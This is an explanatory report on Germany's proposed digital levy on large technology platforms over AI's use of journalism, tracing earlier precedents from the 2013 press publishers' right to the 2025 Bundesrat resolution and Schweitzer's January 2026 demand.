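# The German proposal for a digital levy on US and Chinese technology companies over AI's use of journalism

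## Who makes media policy in Germany, and earlier attempts to charge platforms (to 2024)

The digital levy (*Digitalabgabe*) is a proposed German charge on large online platforms, with the proceeds meant for media. Its legal form is unsettled. On 24 January 2026, Alexander Schweitzer, then premier (*Ministerpräsident*) of Rhineland-Palatinate, one of Germany's 16 states, called for such a levy on large technology companies from the United States and China. He also chaired the Broadcasting Commission (*Rundfunkkommission*), in which the states prepare their joint media law. He argued that AI systems process editorial content and give it away free, which undermines private media.

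Complaints about technology companies' use of journalism predate AI systems. German publishers gained a legal claim against search engines in 2013, the European Commission proposed a tax on platforms in 2018, and from 2019 the federal government tried to subsidise newspapers from its own budget. All three efforts failed, at least in their first form, for different reasons. The division of powers in Germany helps explain why.

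### Three levels of law

Under Articles 30 and 70 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the states hold every power that the text does not give to the federal level, and it gives the federal level very little power over broadcasting. In February 1961, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the federal government was responsible only for the technology of transmission, according to *Medienpolitik in Deutschland* (2007), by the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The states were responsible for everything else, including programmes, the organisation of the broadcasters and studio equipment.

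The internet blurred that line, and in 2007 the federal government and the states settled on a division. A federal statute covered the economic rules for online services, such as liability and data protection, while the states put the rules on content in their own treaty. Copyright and nearly all tax law are federal, although the Bundesrat, the chamber in which the state governments sit, must consent to a tax whose revenue goes partly or wholly to the states. In practice, the states mostly set the rules on how a search engine must treat news sites, while federal law determines whether it must pay for copying the sites' articles and whether its advertising revenue is taxed.

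The European Union sits above both. Its Digital Services Act governs how platforms handle illegal content and systemic risks, its Digital Markets Act restrains the most powerful platforms, and both apply directly in every member state. The German states can only lobby at this level. *Anmerkungen zum Vorschlag der Europäischen Kommission für einen European Media Freedom Act* (2022) lists the changes the Rundfunkkommission wanted in a planned EU media law. The Rundfunkkommission adopted the paper in November 2022 and asked its chair to send it to the responsible vice-president in Brussels. The states were concerned about *Staatsferne* (independence from the state), the German constitutional rule that government may not steer the media, including through funding. Wolfgang Kreißig told a symposium in March 2023 that the states still found the draft law inadequate on this point, according to *Vielfalt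 gewährleisten, Staatsferne sichern* (2023), by die medienanstalten, the association of state media regulators.

The states legislate jointly through state treaties, which become law once their parliaments approve them. The main one is the *Medienstaatsvertrag* (2020), or Media State Treaty, which covers broadcasting and online media. The Broadcasting Commission (*Rundfunkkommission*) drafts treaties and makes recommendations to the conference of premiers (*Ministerpräsidentenkonferenz*), which decides. A reform of youth protection rules shows the usual sequence. On 15 May 2024 the Broadcasting Commission recommended, in *6. MÄStV (JMStV)* (2024), that the premiers adopt the draft at their October meeting, inform the state parliaments and aim to sign by April 2025. The Broadcasting Commission could still make necessary adjustments until the signature. The draft had also gone to the European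 Commission for notification, so no one could adopt it until 4 July 2024. The federal government skipped notification in 2013, and publishers lost their first legal claim against Google as a result.

The parliaments get involved late. In 2019 the Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz, Schweitzer's future office, refused a request for the agendas and minutes of the Broadcasting Commission since January 2017. Its reply, *Ihr Antrag nach dem LTranspG vom 12. Mai 2019* (2019), argued that the Commission's work is largely lawmaking and so falls outside the state's transparency act. It said that treaties are drafted, debated and given their final wording in negotiations among the heads of government and their staffs, not in the parliaments.

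It also lets a single state block the others, because a nationwide treaty needs the approval of all 16. In December 2020 the premier of Saxony-Anhalt withdrew the bill for a higher household contribution to public broadcasting, and the increase stalled everywhere until the Constitutional Court ordered it the following summer.

The chair of the Broadcasting Commission can put a media-law proposal to the premiers, who can turn it into a treaty if they all agree. Neither the commission nor the premiers can enact a federal tax or amend the copyright act. The states must either persuade the federal government to act or introduce a bill through the Bundesrat, which the federal parliament, the Bundestag, would then have to pass.

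### Kinds of payment, and how an AI answer comes about

"Levy" can mean several legally different kinds of payment. A tax is a compulsory payment to the state that goes into the general budget and gives the payer nothing specific in return. A special levy (*Sonderabgabe*) is charged to a defined group for a purpose tied to that group, and the money stays outside the general budget. Cinemas, for example, pay one to help fund German films. A licence fee is paid to a rightholder, not the state, for permission to use a protected work. English speakers often also use "licence fee" for the separate monthly contribution that German households pay for public broadcasting. The form matters partly because the constitution sets different tests for a tax and a special levy.

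An AI answer is text that a search engine or chatbot writes in reply to a question, often from published articles. Google's AI Overviews, which appear above the ordinary search results, are an example. To build such a system, a developer first collects a very large body of text from the web, including news articles, and trains a language model to predict how text continues. The model retains patterns of wording and fact and, occasionally, whole passages. This training is too old to help with a question about yesterday's council vote, so the service searches an index of pages already copied by its crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically. It gives the model the question and the passages that fit it best. The model then writes a few new paragraphs, usually with links to the source pages, which readers satisfied with the answer don't need to open.

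An older kind of search result showed only a headline, a link and a line or two in the publisher's own words, known as a snippet. The German parliament's first attempt to make platforms pay for journalism concerned these snippets.

### The press publishers' right, 2013 to 2021

Publishers had complained for years that Google earned money from a search service that their articles made useful. The coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals that took office in 2009 promised them a remedy, and the press publishers' right (*Leistungsschutzrecht*) came into force on 1 August 2013. It was separate from the author's copyright, and record companies and film producers already had comparable rights. For one year after publication, commercial search engines and similar services needed the publisher's permission to show its content, and the publisher could charge for it.

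However, shortly before the vote the coalition had exempted individual words and "the smallest text excerpts" without specifying a length, so it was unclear whether an ordinary two-line snippet needed a licence. An arbitration board at the German Patent and Trade Mark Office suggested a limit of seven words in 2015, not counting the search terms, but by then the question had already been settled in the market.

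VG Media, a collecting society that negotiated for Axel Springer and many other publishers, had asked for up to 11 per cent of the revenue it attributed to showing press excerpts. Google refused, and in autumn 2014 it announced that it would show only a headline and link, without an excerpt or preview picture, for publishers who insisted on payment. Most of them promptly allowed Google to keep using their excerpts for free. Springer held out with four of its sites, and within about two weeks it measured a fall of almost 40 per cent in visits from Google's search results and almost 80 per cent in visits from Google News. Springer then gave Google permission too.

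Although the law was aimed at Google as the dominant search engine, for a time it left Google with better news results than its competitors. Smaller German portals such as GMX and Web.de had dropped the VG Media publishers from their search results to avoid the risk of having to pay, and the free permission applied only to Google.

The price was zero because, although the publishers owned a right, Google could show less of their work instead of paying for it. Dropping an excerpt did Google very little harm but lost the publisher a large share of its readers. That imbalance persisted over the following decade. In its *Memorandum zur Lage der freien Presse* (2024), the magazine publishers' association, the Medienverband der freien Presse, put Google's share of German web searches at 96 per cent. It estimated from its own data that Google's lists of links brought in about half of all visits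 to publishers' sites, and as much as 80 per cent for some. The association is an interested party, though the Springer experiment points the same way.

VG Media sued Google in Berlin anyway, and the Berlin court referred a procedural question to the EU Court of Justice. EU law requires member states to notify the European Commission of draft technical rules aimed specifically at online services, so that the Commission and other governments can object before the rules take effect. Germany had not notified the Commission of the press publishers' right. On 12 September 2019 the Court of Justice held that the right, by then six years old, was such a rule and that, without notification, nobody could enforce it against a private company, so the judges did not need to decide what a snippet was worth.

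By then the EU had created its own right for press publishers. Article 15 of the copyright directive of April 2019 gives them control over online uses by commercial services for two years. It exempts links, single words and "very short extracts", which moved the old dispute over how long a free extract could be into European law. Germany brought the new right into force on 7 June 2021 and required that authors receive at least a third of the income. This resolved the notification problem, but the bargaining problem remained. For 2022 VG Media's successor, Corint Media, asked Google for €420 million, and Google offered €3.2 million. Google had meanwhile started signing individual contracts with larger publishers for its News Showcase product, which gave those publishers some money and weakened the case for negotiating together.

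For later advocates of a levy, the main lesson was that licence fees leave platforms with leverage. A fee is due only if the platform uses the content, so a platform that can do without any one publisher can threaten to stop using its work. A tax or levy is due whether or not the platform uses the content. That is its main advantage over copyright, but it is also a weakness, because a company that pays regardless of use has no particular reason to use less or to treat publishers better. The other lesson was that Germany should notify the European Commission before adopting such a law.

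### The European Commission's digital services tax of 2018

On 21 March 2018 the European Commission proposed an interim digital services tax, which would apply to a large company's revenue from digital services in a country, whatever its profit there. The proposal was unrelated to journalism. It addressed an objection from the finance ministers of larger countries that platforms could earn a great deal from users in a country while owing almost no tax there, because ordinary corporate tax follows a company's offices, staff and declared profit.

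The tax would have been 3 per cent of revenue from advertising targeted at a platform's users, from online marketplaces and other services that bring users together, and from selling data about users. The Commission left out revenue from supplying digital content, so film streaming and online newspapers would have paid nothing. A company would have been liable only if its worldwide revenue was above €750 million a year and its taxable revenue in the EU was above €50 million. A platform with €2 billion worldwide and €60 million of taxable revenue in the EU would have owed €1.8 million, but it would have owed nothing if its taxable EU revenue had been €40 million.

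Each country was to tax a share of the revenue based on where the users were. For advertising, that share depended on how often an advertisement appeared on devices in the country. If a quarter of the displays were in Germany, Germany would tax a quarter of the revenue. The Commission expected the tax to raise about €5 billion a year across the EU.

The main economic objection was that the tax fell on revenue rather than profit. A 3 per cent tax on revenue takes a tenth of the profit of a company with a 30 per cent margin and nearly a third for one with a 10 per cent margin, and even a company making a loss has to pay it. Defenders replied that the tax was a stopgap until the world's governments agreed on new rules for taxing profits, and that the thresholds exempted smaller firms. Political objections mattered more, and EU tax law needs the consent of every member state. Ireland, where many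 American platforms have their European headquarters, opposed the tax. So did Denmark, Sweden and Finland, small exporting economies with little to gain from a rule that taxes companies where their customers are. Germany also hesitated because it worried that the United States would retaliate against German exports, especially cars.

In December 2018 France and Germany tried to save the plan by narrowing it to a tax on online advertising, but the finance ministers gave up in March 2019. Several countries went ahead with their own taxes. France adopted a 3 per cent tax in July 2019, and Austria adopted a narrower one on online advertising. Germany waited for the worldwide agreement on taxing profits that governments were negotiating at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

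Supporters of charging platforms could conclude from this that one reluctant government is enough to stop a European tax, and that a country willing to face American displeasure can act alone. Revenue from the proposed tax would have gone into general budgets, so publishers would have received none of it without a separate decision to spend it on media. The tax would have covered advertising, marketplaces and sales of user data, which suited the platforms of 2018. It would have applied to advertisements beside an AI answer, but probably not to a monthly chatbot subscription.

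### The press subsidies that nobody could pay out

The federal budget included money for the subsidies, but the government could not find a lawful and workable way to pay it out.

The background was the decline of print. Hartung (2020), in *Pressemedien in der Subventionsfalle?*, described a printing works in Erfurt that the Funke media group planned to close. It was printing 200,000 copies of three daily papers, down from 550,000 almost thirty years earlier. When fewer copies are delivered over the same routes, each becomes more expensive to deliver. The Bundestag's budget committee first set aside €40 million in November 2019 to help with delivery. In July 2020 parliament replaced this with a larger programme for the "digital transformation" of publishing. *Ausgewählte Fördermaßnahmen*, an annex to a later report for the economics ministry, records the terms. The programme provided €220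 million over 2020 to 2022 and was open to publishers of subscription newspapers, magazines and free advertising papers with at least 30 per cent editorial content. Publishers had to have delivered printed copies in 2019 and had to pay 55 per cent of each digital investment themselves.

Oddly, the fund for going digital was closed to publishers that had already done so. In December 2020 the Forum Gemeinnütziger Journalismus, an alliance for non-profit journalism, told the economics ministry in *Für eine Beteiligung gemeinnütziger digitaler Publisher und Organisationen* that the plan would disadvantage non-profit digital publishers.

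The printed press was unhappy too. €180 million of the money was available only in 2021, and publishers told the ministry that they could not apply for, carry out and finish digital projects by December. Some could not raise the 55 per cent, especially the free papers, whose advertising had collapsed in the pandemic. On 29 March 2021, a journalist and a lawyer threatened to sue. The Constitutional Court had ruled in 1989 that the state may subsidise the press, even selectively, if its criteria are neutral as to opinion, but that no publisher has a right to such money. *Umfang der Institutsgarantie der grundgesetzlich verbürgten Pressefreiheit sowie Zulässigkeit staatlicher Fördermaßnahmen* (2020), by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, sets out this case law. The complaint concerned who sets the criteria. Because the programme rested on a line in the budget rather than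 its own statute, officials would make the essential decisions about who received press funding.

The ministry tried to rescue the scheme by turning it back into a delivery subsidy, now justified by the pandemic. The draft amendment, prepared in the name of the AG Haushalt der Fraktionen CDU/CSU und SPD (2021), the governing parties' budget working group, left officials almost no discretion. A publisher that could show any fall in advertising revenue would receive a fixed sum for each copy delivered in 2019: 3.3 cents for a subscription newspaper, 3.6 cents for a magazine and 1.3 cents for a free paper, up to €1.8 million per company. A regional daily that delivered 100,000 copies on 300 days would have received €990,000. The formula was a rather good way to limit state influence over publishers but a crude way to help journalism, because it rewarded copies whatever they contained beyond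 the minimum editorial share. The officials also expected digital-only publishers to object that it treated them unequally.

The amendment did not make it into the supplementary budget. On 27 April 2021, the memo *Einstellung des Programms zur Verlagsförderung* (Jungbluth and Albers, 2021) advised the economics minister to drop the programme. A proper statute could not clear the Bundesrat before 17 September, and the European Commission would then have to examine it as state aid, so paying out the money that year was not realistic. The day before the memo, the publishers' associations had told the ministry that they had no real interest in the programme as it stood. They would not advise their members to apply, because a successful lawsuit might force recipients to repay the money.

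The next coalition promised in 2021 to secure the nationwide supply of newspapers and magazines and to examine suitable kinds of funding. The economics ministry commissioned a study, *Erforderlichkeit und Möglichkeit einer Bundesförderung für die Pressewirtschaft*, for which Niederprüm, Kühling and colleagues (2022) interviewed industry representatives and surveyed more than 2,450 people. They found that newspaper circulation had fallen by more than 4 per cent a year since 2016, that digital business brought in only about 12 per cent of newspaper publishers' revenue in 2020, and that the average subscriber was around 60 years old.

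They also described a dilemma that any journalism fund faces, including one financed by a levy. Simple criteria such as circulation keep the state out of editorial matters, but the money then goes to everyone, regardless of quality or innovation. Criteria that reward good or innovative journalism require someone to judge individual applicants, and the finer the judgement, the harder it is to reconcile with independence from the state.

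No federal subsidy followed, and by September 2023 the newspaper publishers were asking for a tax cut instead. Sigrun Albert, who ran their association, the BDZV, told Grimberg and Riedel in *BDZV-Hauptgeschäftsführerin Sigrun Albert* that delivery now cost many publishers more than their newsrooms did, and that the best remedy was to cut value-added tax on newspapers to zero. A zero rate needs little paperwork, also helps digital publishers and gives officials no say over who benefits. Albert conceded that the states would need persuading because they share the revenue from the tax.

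Media economists have been more sceptical of both ideas. In *Demokratie beginnt im Lokalen*, a study for the Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green party, Wellbrock, Künzler and colleagues (2025) rated both delivery subsidies and a tax cut as inefficient, because much of the money would go to publishers who would have carried on without it. Delivery subsidies also reward print and so discourage the move away from it. They preferred automatic grants towards newsroom costs, covering a smaller share for larger recipients, together with charitable status for journalism and an innovation fund. To limit state influence, they would place an expert body with mixed membership between government and publishers, and let bodies such as the press council define journalism. Sweden, Norway and Denmark have subsidised their media for decades and still rank at or near the top for press freedom, so public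 money evidently need not make the press less independent. But their programmes were long established, while Germany in 2021 was trying to create one in a few months.

For advocates of a levy, the subsidy affair is the least encouraging precedent, because it suggests that distributing the money may be harder than raising it. A levy would still need a statute that sets out who receives what, criteria that would survive a lawsuit from those left out, and probably EU approval.

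In June 2024 the Medienverband der freien Presse said that nothing had happened on the coalition's 2021 promise. In its memorandum, it made five demands of politicians, none of which was for a levy on platforms. It wanted tougher enforcement of competition law against the platforms, lighter data protection rules, limits on the public broadcasters and a cut in value-added tax. It also wanted publishers to have the right to refuse the use of their content for AI and to be paid where they allowed it.

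## The federal plan for a platform levy and the states' response (2025)

The levy entered federal policy in April 2025, when the Christian Democrats (CDU), their Bavarian sister party (CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to govern together. In their coalition agreement (SPD, 2025), they promised to "examine the introduction of a levy on online platforms that use media content". They added only that the proceeds should benefit Germany as a location for media (*Medienstandort*).

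A government can examine a levy and decide against it. The German word used, *Abgabe*, covers both a tax and a special levy, and the parties gave no rate, threshold or date. They also did not define "use", although the definition largely determines who pays. A search engine uses media content when it shows a snippet, an AI company does when it trains a model on articles, and a social network arguably does when its members post links to them. *Medienstandort* is equally open to interpretation, because it doesn't limit the money to journalism, and the chapter on culture and media also covers film, music and computer games.

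The coalition's working group on culture and media had written almost the same clause by 24 March, but its draft, AG 14's *Kultur und Medien* (2025), lists the examination of a levy as disputed by the "B side", the negotiators' shorthand for the CDU and CSU. The draft also included a firm promise to cut value-added tax on newspapers and magazines to zero, at an estimated cost of €700 million a year. The parties dropped the tax cut from the media chapter and kept the levy clause, which cost the budget nothing. Publishers, who had been asking for the tax cut since at least 2023, instead got an examination of a levy and a promise of talks about newspaper delivery.

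### Weimer's 10 per cent

Because the clause was in the media chapter, it became the responsibility of Wolfram Weimer, the federal commissioner for culture and media, rather than the finance minister. Weimer is a former publisher and editor who belongs to no party. He is not a full cabinet minister, but he is close to the chancellor, Friedrich Merz (CDU).

In an interview with *Stern* magazine published on 29 May 2025, Weimer proposed a rate of 10 per cent, which he called "moderate and legitimate", according to Bloomberg Tax's *German Minister Eyes New Digital Tax as US Prepares Pushback* (2025). He wanted the levy to apply to large platforms such as Google and Meta, which he argued earned billions in Germany and benefited from its media, culture and infrastructure but paid hardly any tax there. The Cyprus Mail's *Germany seeks to levy 10 per cent tax on online platforms* (2025) reported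 that his office was already drafting a bill, but that he also wanted to talk to the platforms about alternatives such as voluntary contributions.

Weimer modelled his levy on Austria's tax on online advertising, which has been 5 per cent since 2020. The Austrian tax applies to companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million a year and at least €25 million from online advertising in Austria. Weimer proposed a rate of 10 per cent, double Austria's.

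Austria introduced its 2020 tax on online advertising to close a gap in its existing advertising tax. The heise online article *Weimer wants to continue taxing digital platforms* explained that Austria had charged 5 per cent on advertising in newspapers, on posters and on radio and television since 2000. Online advertising was exempt, which favoured the platforms. Germany doesn't tax printed or broadcast advertising, so a German copy of the tax would treat online advertising worse than other advertising. Some supporters would consider that a merit, but Austria's reason for the tax would not apply in Germany.

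The model is also a poor match for the coalition's clause. Austria taxes advertising revenue regardless of what appears beside the advertisements, so a large platform pays even if it carries no journalism. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions and carries no advertising owes nothing, however many newspaper articles it uses.

Weimer had little support in the cabinet. Katherina Reiche (CDU), the economics minister, said that Germany should be talking about fewer trade barriers while the EU was negotiating with the United States over tariffs, according to heise online's *Digital tax push hit*. In July, Merz described a digital tax that would not start a new dispute with Washington as "squaring the circle". The finance minister, Lars Klingbeil (SPD), was more interested in an international minimum tax on companies. Weimer still said in August that the CDU/CSU, SPD and Greens in the Bundestag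 clearly agreed on a digital tax. He said it could raise billions to protect German media from "American and Chinese monopolists".

The government's official position was much more cautious. On 12 August the Bundesregierung (2025), the federal government, answered 17 written questions from the Greens about the plan. It said the work was at an early stage and that it was considering both a tax and a special levy. It had not settled the rate, the thresholds or the definition of an online platform, and it could not estimate the revenue until it had. It was still checking whether a levy would comply with EU rules on state aid and the single market. Weimer's office was leading the work and had involved the finance ministry. Its talks with the platforms had not produced a voluntary agreement.

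The Greens had also listed six possible bases for the levy: the number of users in Germany, the number of advertisements shown there, German advertising revenue, German profit, total German revenue and the data traffic a platform causes. The choice matters for AI companies because a fixed charge per user would apply to a popular chatbot even if its company had no advertising and lost money, while a percentage of profit would raise nothing from that company. The government did not rule any of the six in or out.

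When asked what it had learned from the press publishers' right, the government replied that the right and the levy were separate instruments with different aims. It did not say whether the right had succeeded, and mentioned only that the European Commission would start evaluating the copyright directive in June 2026.

In October Weimer brought AI into his argument. osna.fm's *Germany Eyes "Digital Tax" to Fund Media and Counter Big Tech* reports that he told the broadcaster ntv that AI companies had systematically raided the world's knowledge to train their language models, and that he questioned whether they had obtained consent. But he still wanted to follow the Austrian model, which is unrelated to AI training. He promised a key points paper (the outline a German ministry often publishes before a bill) for November and wanted the law in 2026.

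### Supporters and their terms

Outside the cabinet Weimer found plenty of support, but many of his supporters had a somewhat different levy in mind.

Fabian Mehring, Bavaria's digital minister, backed him the day after the *Stern* interview appeared. In the Bayerisches Digitalministerium's *Mehring begrüßt Digitalabgabe-Vorstoß aus Berlin* (2025), he said he had proposed a digital tax like France's or Austria's in 2024. Only platform companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million would pay, and only part of the proceeds would go to journalism, especially local and regional media. He would have preferred the same rules in all 27 EU countries, because he thought the American companies and President Trump would take a market of 450 million people more seriously.

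Mehring also welcomed Weimer's timetable, which called for key points in 2025 and a law in 2026. In the same statement, the Bayerisches Digitalministerium's *Mehring* (2025), he said the charge should fall on online advertising revenue, and he used the German words for "tax" and "levy" interchangeably. He may not have been speaking for the whole Bavarian government. The state parliament took up a Green motion and asked the government to explain its position on a levy initiative in the Bundesrat (Bayerischer Landtag, *Digitale Giganten beteiligen*).

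The CDU group in Baden-Württemberg's parliament wanted all the money to go to the media. On 17 September it adopted the paper *Medienförderung neu gestalten* (2025), which supports a charge of about 10 per cent on advertising shown to German users on devices with a German internet address, above some minimum amount. The group interpreted "media" broadly, and its list of uses included newspaper delivery, radio transmission, stronger competition authorities, data protection and the games industry. It advised caution because of the tariff dispute.

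Tax proceeds would be hard to reserve for media, because a government looking for savings might well keep the money in the general budget, as heise online pointed out in August. The CDU and Greens in the North Rhine-Westphalia parliament therefore insisted that the levy was not a tax in the classical sense. Their motion of 28 October, *Bundesratsinitiativen zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe für sehr große Online-Plattformen* (2025), proposed that an independent body manage the proceeds and spend all of them on media diversity. Calling a charge something else doesn't settle whether it is legally a tax, but the motion shows why the states came to prefer a special levy. Nathanael Liminski, the state's media minister, had already backed Weimer and hoped for billions for journalists and other creative workers.

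In June 2024 the magazine publishers did not ask for a levy, but by spring 2025 the Bündnis Zukunft Presse, an alliance backed by publishers' associations, was one of the levy's keenest supporters. The alliance's spokesmen, Matthias Ditzen-Blanke and Philipp Welte, wanted the revenue to help finance editorial media directly rather than be absorbed into the federal budget.

Martin Rabanus, the SPD's media spokesman in the Bundestag, also favoured a levy, but said it could not replace the enforcement of copyright and the press publishers' right. On 15 October, the opposition Greens tabled their own motion, *Digitalabgabe für Werbeumsätze einführen* ("Introduce a digital levy on advertising revenue"; Lührmann, Otte and colleagues, 2025).

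### The Bundesrat's request

On 9 September 2025, Schleswig-Holstein's premier, Daniel Günther (CDU), submitted a motion to the Bundesrat for a digital levy on online platforms (*Entschließung des Bundesrates zur Einführung einer Digitalabgabe für Online-Plattformen*, printed paper 464/25, 2025). Without mentioning AI, his government warned that the growing share of advertising budgets going to large international platforms threatened the existence of some local and regional media.

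Günther's government wanted a federal law that would create a levy and a special fund to hold the proceeds. It named no companies, but only "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines" would pay, which the EU's Digital Services Act defines as services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Small platforms and start-ups would be exempt. The state argued that charging them would discourage investment and strengthen the large international companies.

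Using an existing definition avoids a dispute over which companies count as large. However, the EU wrote this one to decide which services need closer supervision, and a service's number of users is a poor measure of how much journalism it uses or how much advertising it sells. At the time, the European Commission's list included Zalando, a German fashion retailer, and Wikipedia, which carries no advertising. It also included Google's search engine, which displays Google's AI answers, but no stand-alone chatbot.

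The Bundesrat's committees for culture, digital affairs and the economy rewrote the motion, while its finance committee accepted the original, according to recommendations printed on 5 December (Bundesrat, 2025). The full chamber adopted the rewritten text on 19 December, asking the federal government to present a bill promptly "on the basis of the coalition agreement", preferably for a special levy rather than a tax (Bundesrat, 2025).

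The committees had also dropped the special fund and restored a coalition condition that Schleswig-Holstein had left out, that the platforms use media content. They kept the exemption for small platforms and start-ups, but the EU's definition of a very large platform now served only as guidance, so the federal government could leave out a company such as Zalando. To keep bureaucracy down, they suggested that the state media authorities, which supervise private broadcasters, administer the levy.

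Schleswig-Holstein had listed "broadcasting" among the beneficiaries, which could have included public broadcasters, but the final text refers to private broadcasting, along with publishers and local and regional media. The states wanted the money to go especially where the market made it hard for media to cover their costs. They left how to distribute it to later talks with the federal government, on condition that independence from the state was secure at every stage.

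Schleswig-Holstein and Baden-Württemberg sponsored the motion, and the Bundesrat's *Plenarprotokoll 1060* (2025) lists no speakers on it. The resolution is not binding. At the same session, the Bundesrat sent the Bundestag its own bill on procedure for fines, so it could in principle have drafted a levy too. Instead it asked the federal government for a bill and based its request on an agreement that had promised only to examine a levy.

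### The Broadcasting Commission's 29 proposals

The states were also working on their own media law, the Digital Media State Treaty, through the Broadcasting Commission that Schweitzer chaired. They had divided the planned treaty into two parts. The first, published in June 2025, mainly implements EU law (Meese, 2025, *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*). The second was to contain the new rules for platforms and AI. In February the commission had asked the state governments' broadcasting officials for proposals, and on 22 October it discussed the proposals in Mainz.

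In its decision, *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (2025), the Rundfunkkommission agreed on general aims, not a draft law. These included putting private media on a sounder economic basis, making journalism easier to find online and reforming the law on media concentration. The commission only took note of the officials' detailed proposals, asked the officials to continue their work and planned to decide in summer 2026. It said that "further media-specific funding instruments" needed examination, but did not name any or say who would pay for them.

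The annexed table, the Rundfunkkommission's *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (2025), lists 29 proposals, none of which is a levy, and the laws that would have to change for each.

The seventh proposal comes closest. It would create a statutory right to payment when companies use copyrighted works to train or run generative AI. The right could arise automatically, or only for rightholders who had recorded a claim to payment in a central register. Collecting societies would handle the claims. This resembles a licence fee more than a levy, because a local paper whose articles no AI company used would get nothing, although it might well qualify for a share of a levy. The officials classed the proposal as a matter for EU and federal law, particularly the federal copyright act, so the states could not introduce it themselves.

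The officials assigned their fifth proposal to the same levels. They wanted lawmakers to clarify whether the text and data mining exception in copyright law covers the training of generative AI, and how a publisher can validly opt out. The exception permits automated analysis of works unless the rightholder has reserved the right.

The AI rules that the officials placed in the states' Media State Treaty mostly concerned how AI services should operate. Providers might have to name and link their sources, check answers against reliable sources, take responsibility for generated content and give media companies someone to contact about the use of their work. To help local and regional media, the officials suggested reviewing the ban on regionalised advertising and expressly including local and regional services in the rules that make valuable content easier to find. Otherwise they wrote in general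 terms that business models and regulation needed rethinking.

The table probably omits a levy because the officials saw it as Weimer's project and Schleswig-Holstein had already put it before the Bundesrat. The states' lack of power over federal taxes cannot fully explain the omission, since the table includes changes to copyright, competition law and EU directives that the states could only lobby for.

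### Undecided at the end of 2025

Weimer's key points did not appear in November or December, and they were still missing in November 2026, according to *Big Tech zahlt immer weniger Steuern* (Turki, 2026). The digital industry's association, Bitkom (2025), opposed a levy partly because it expected higher prices. In November 2025 it observed that it was still unclear what the levy would be charged on. The government had still not confirmed this six months after Weimer named a rate of 10 per cent.

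The supporters also disagreed about what kind of charge to introduce. Weimer's model was an Austrian tax, the Bundesrat preferred a special levy, and the federal government had committed to neither. They had not agreed on how to distribute the money either, the problem that had made the federal press subsidy fail in 2021. Schleswig-Holstein had wanted a special fund and North Rhine-Westphalia's governing parties an independent body, while the Bundesrat had chosen the state media authorities without saying how they should select recipients.

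It was also unclear whether AI companies would have to pay. Google would probably have owed a levy under any of these plans because of its size and advertising business, whether or not it offered AI answers. A company that offered only a chatbot and sold no advertising would not have owed an Austrian-style tax, and the Bundesrat had not said whether such a company counted as a platform or search engine.

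## What Schweitzer demanded, and the two proposals that followed (24 to 26 January 2026)

Schweitzer made his demand in an interview that the *Rheinische Post*, a Düsseldorf newspaper, published on Saturday, 24 January 2026. Five weeks earlier, the Bundesrat had asked the federal government for a bill. His state, Rhineland-Palatinate, was eight weeks away from an election that led to a change of government. On Monday, 26 January, Nathanael Liminski (CDU), the media minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, outlined a levy of his own, and the presidium of Schweitzer's party, the SPD, called for a tax.

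An English account of the interview, osna.fm's *German Media Minister Urges Quick Digital Tax on Foreign Tech Giants*, reads like a rough translation. In it, Schweitzer complains that the companies "receive no tax from Germany whatsoever", but he presumably said that they pay no levy in Germany, since he went on to call their tax burden very low. The article also uses "tax" and "levy" interchangeably, so it is unclear from this account which legal form he had in mind.

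### The argument of the interview

Put in order, his argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems take content that newsrooms have produced, process it and offer the result free of charge.
2. This puts the business models of many private media companies in doubt.
3. Large US or Chinese technology companies supply the vast majority of these systems.
4. Those companies pay no levy in Germany and generally very little tax, which is unfair to media companies.
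5. Their algorithms also determine what users see, which distorts reality and affects the political climate and public debate.
6. Citizens find it harder and harder to tell reliable information from misinformation.
7. Germany therefore urgently needs an instrument to protect the diversity of its media, and the technology companies should pay for it.

In the first step, Schweitzer objected to what AI systems offer the public, whereas Weimer had complained in October that AI companies were training their models on the world's knowledge without consent.

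Many news sites are free to read, just as AI answers are, and earn their money from advertising. An AI answer hurts such a site when the reader doesn't visit it and so sees neither the advertisements nor an offer to subscribe. If the article is behind a paywall, the answer also gives away part of what the publisher sells. Public broadcasters can lose visits in the same way, but they are funded mainly by the household contribution, which is probably why Schweitzer spoke only of private media. The osna.fm report gives no figures from him on how many visits publishers lose to AI answers.

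The companies' nationality adds nothing to the case for payment. If the wrong is processing articles without paying for them, a French or German AI company that does the same owes publishers just as much. The complaint that the companies pay no levy is also weak by itself, because Germany had no such levy for anyone to pay. It requires a comparison with companies that do bear a special burden for the sake of media diversity, which Liminski made two days later.

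### Unpaid use, low tax and power over opinion

Schweitzer complained that AI companies use journalism without paying for it, pay little tax, and have too much power over public opinion. Each complaint supports a different remedy, and a levy is not the obvious one for any of them.

The natural remedy for unpaid use is for the company to pay the publisher or author whose work it used, in proportion to the use. This could be a licence fee or, if lawmakers don't want to leave the matter to negotiation, a statutory right to payment. Officials had already put plans for such a right before Schweitzer's own commission in October 2025, as heise online's *Countries Want Royalties for AI* reported. In February 2026, the newspaper publishers' association BDZV (2026) also demanded that media companies decide whether others may use their content and that anyone who uses it pay. It thought changes to competition,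 telecommunications and copyright law and to the states' planned treaty could achieve this.

A levy, by contrast, would separate payment from use. Supporters can point out that it is very hard to trace a single article's contribution to a language model, and that a small newspaper would earn little from licences anyway. These are good reasons to pay publishers collectively, but a collecting society can also do that with licence fees.

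Schweitzer called the companies' low tax burden unfair to media providers, presumably because the two compete for the same advertising. That burden could be raised through, for instance, a digital services tax or a higher minimum tax on profits. But, as with the European Commission's 2018 plan, a higher tax wouldn't by itself leave any publisher better off. The complaint also fits some AI companies badly, because a company that makes a loss normally owes no tax on profit, however fair the rules are, so a low tax bill doesn't show that it has avoided tax.

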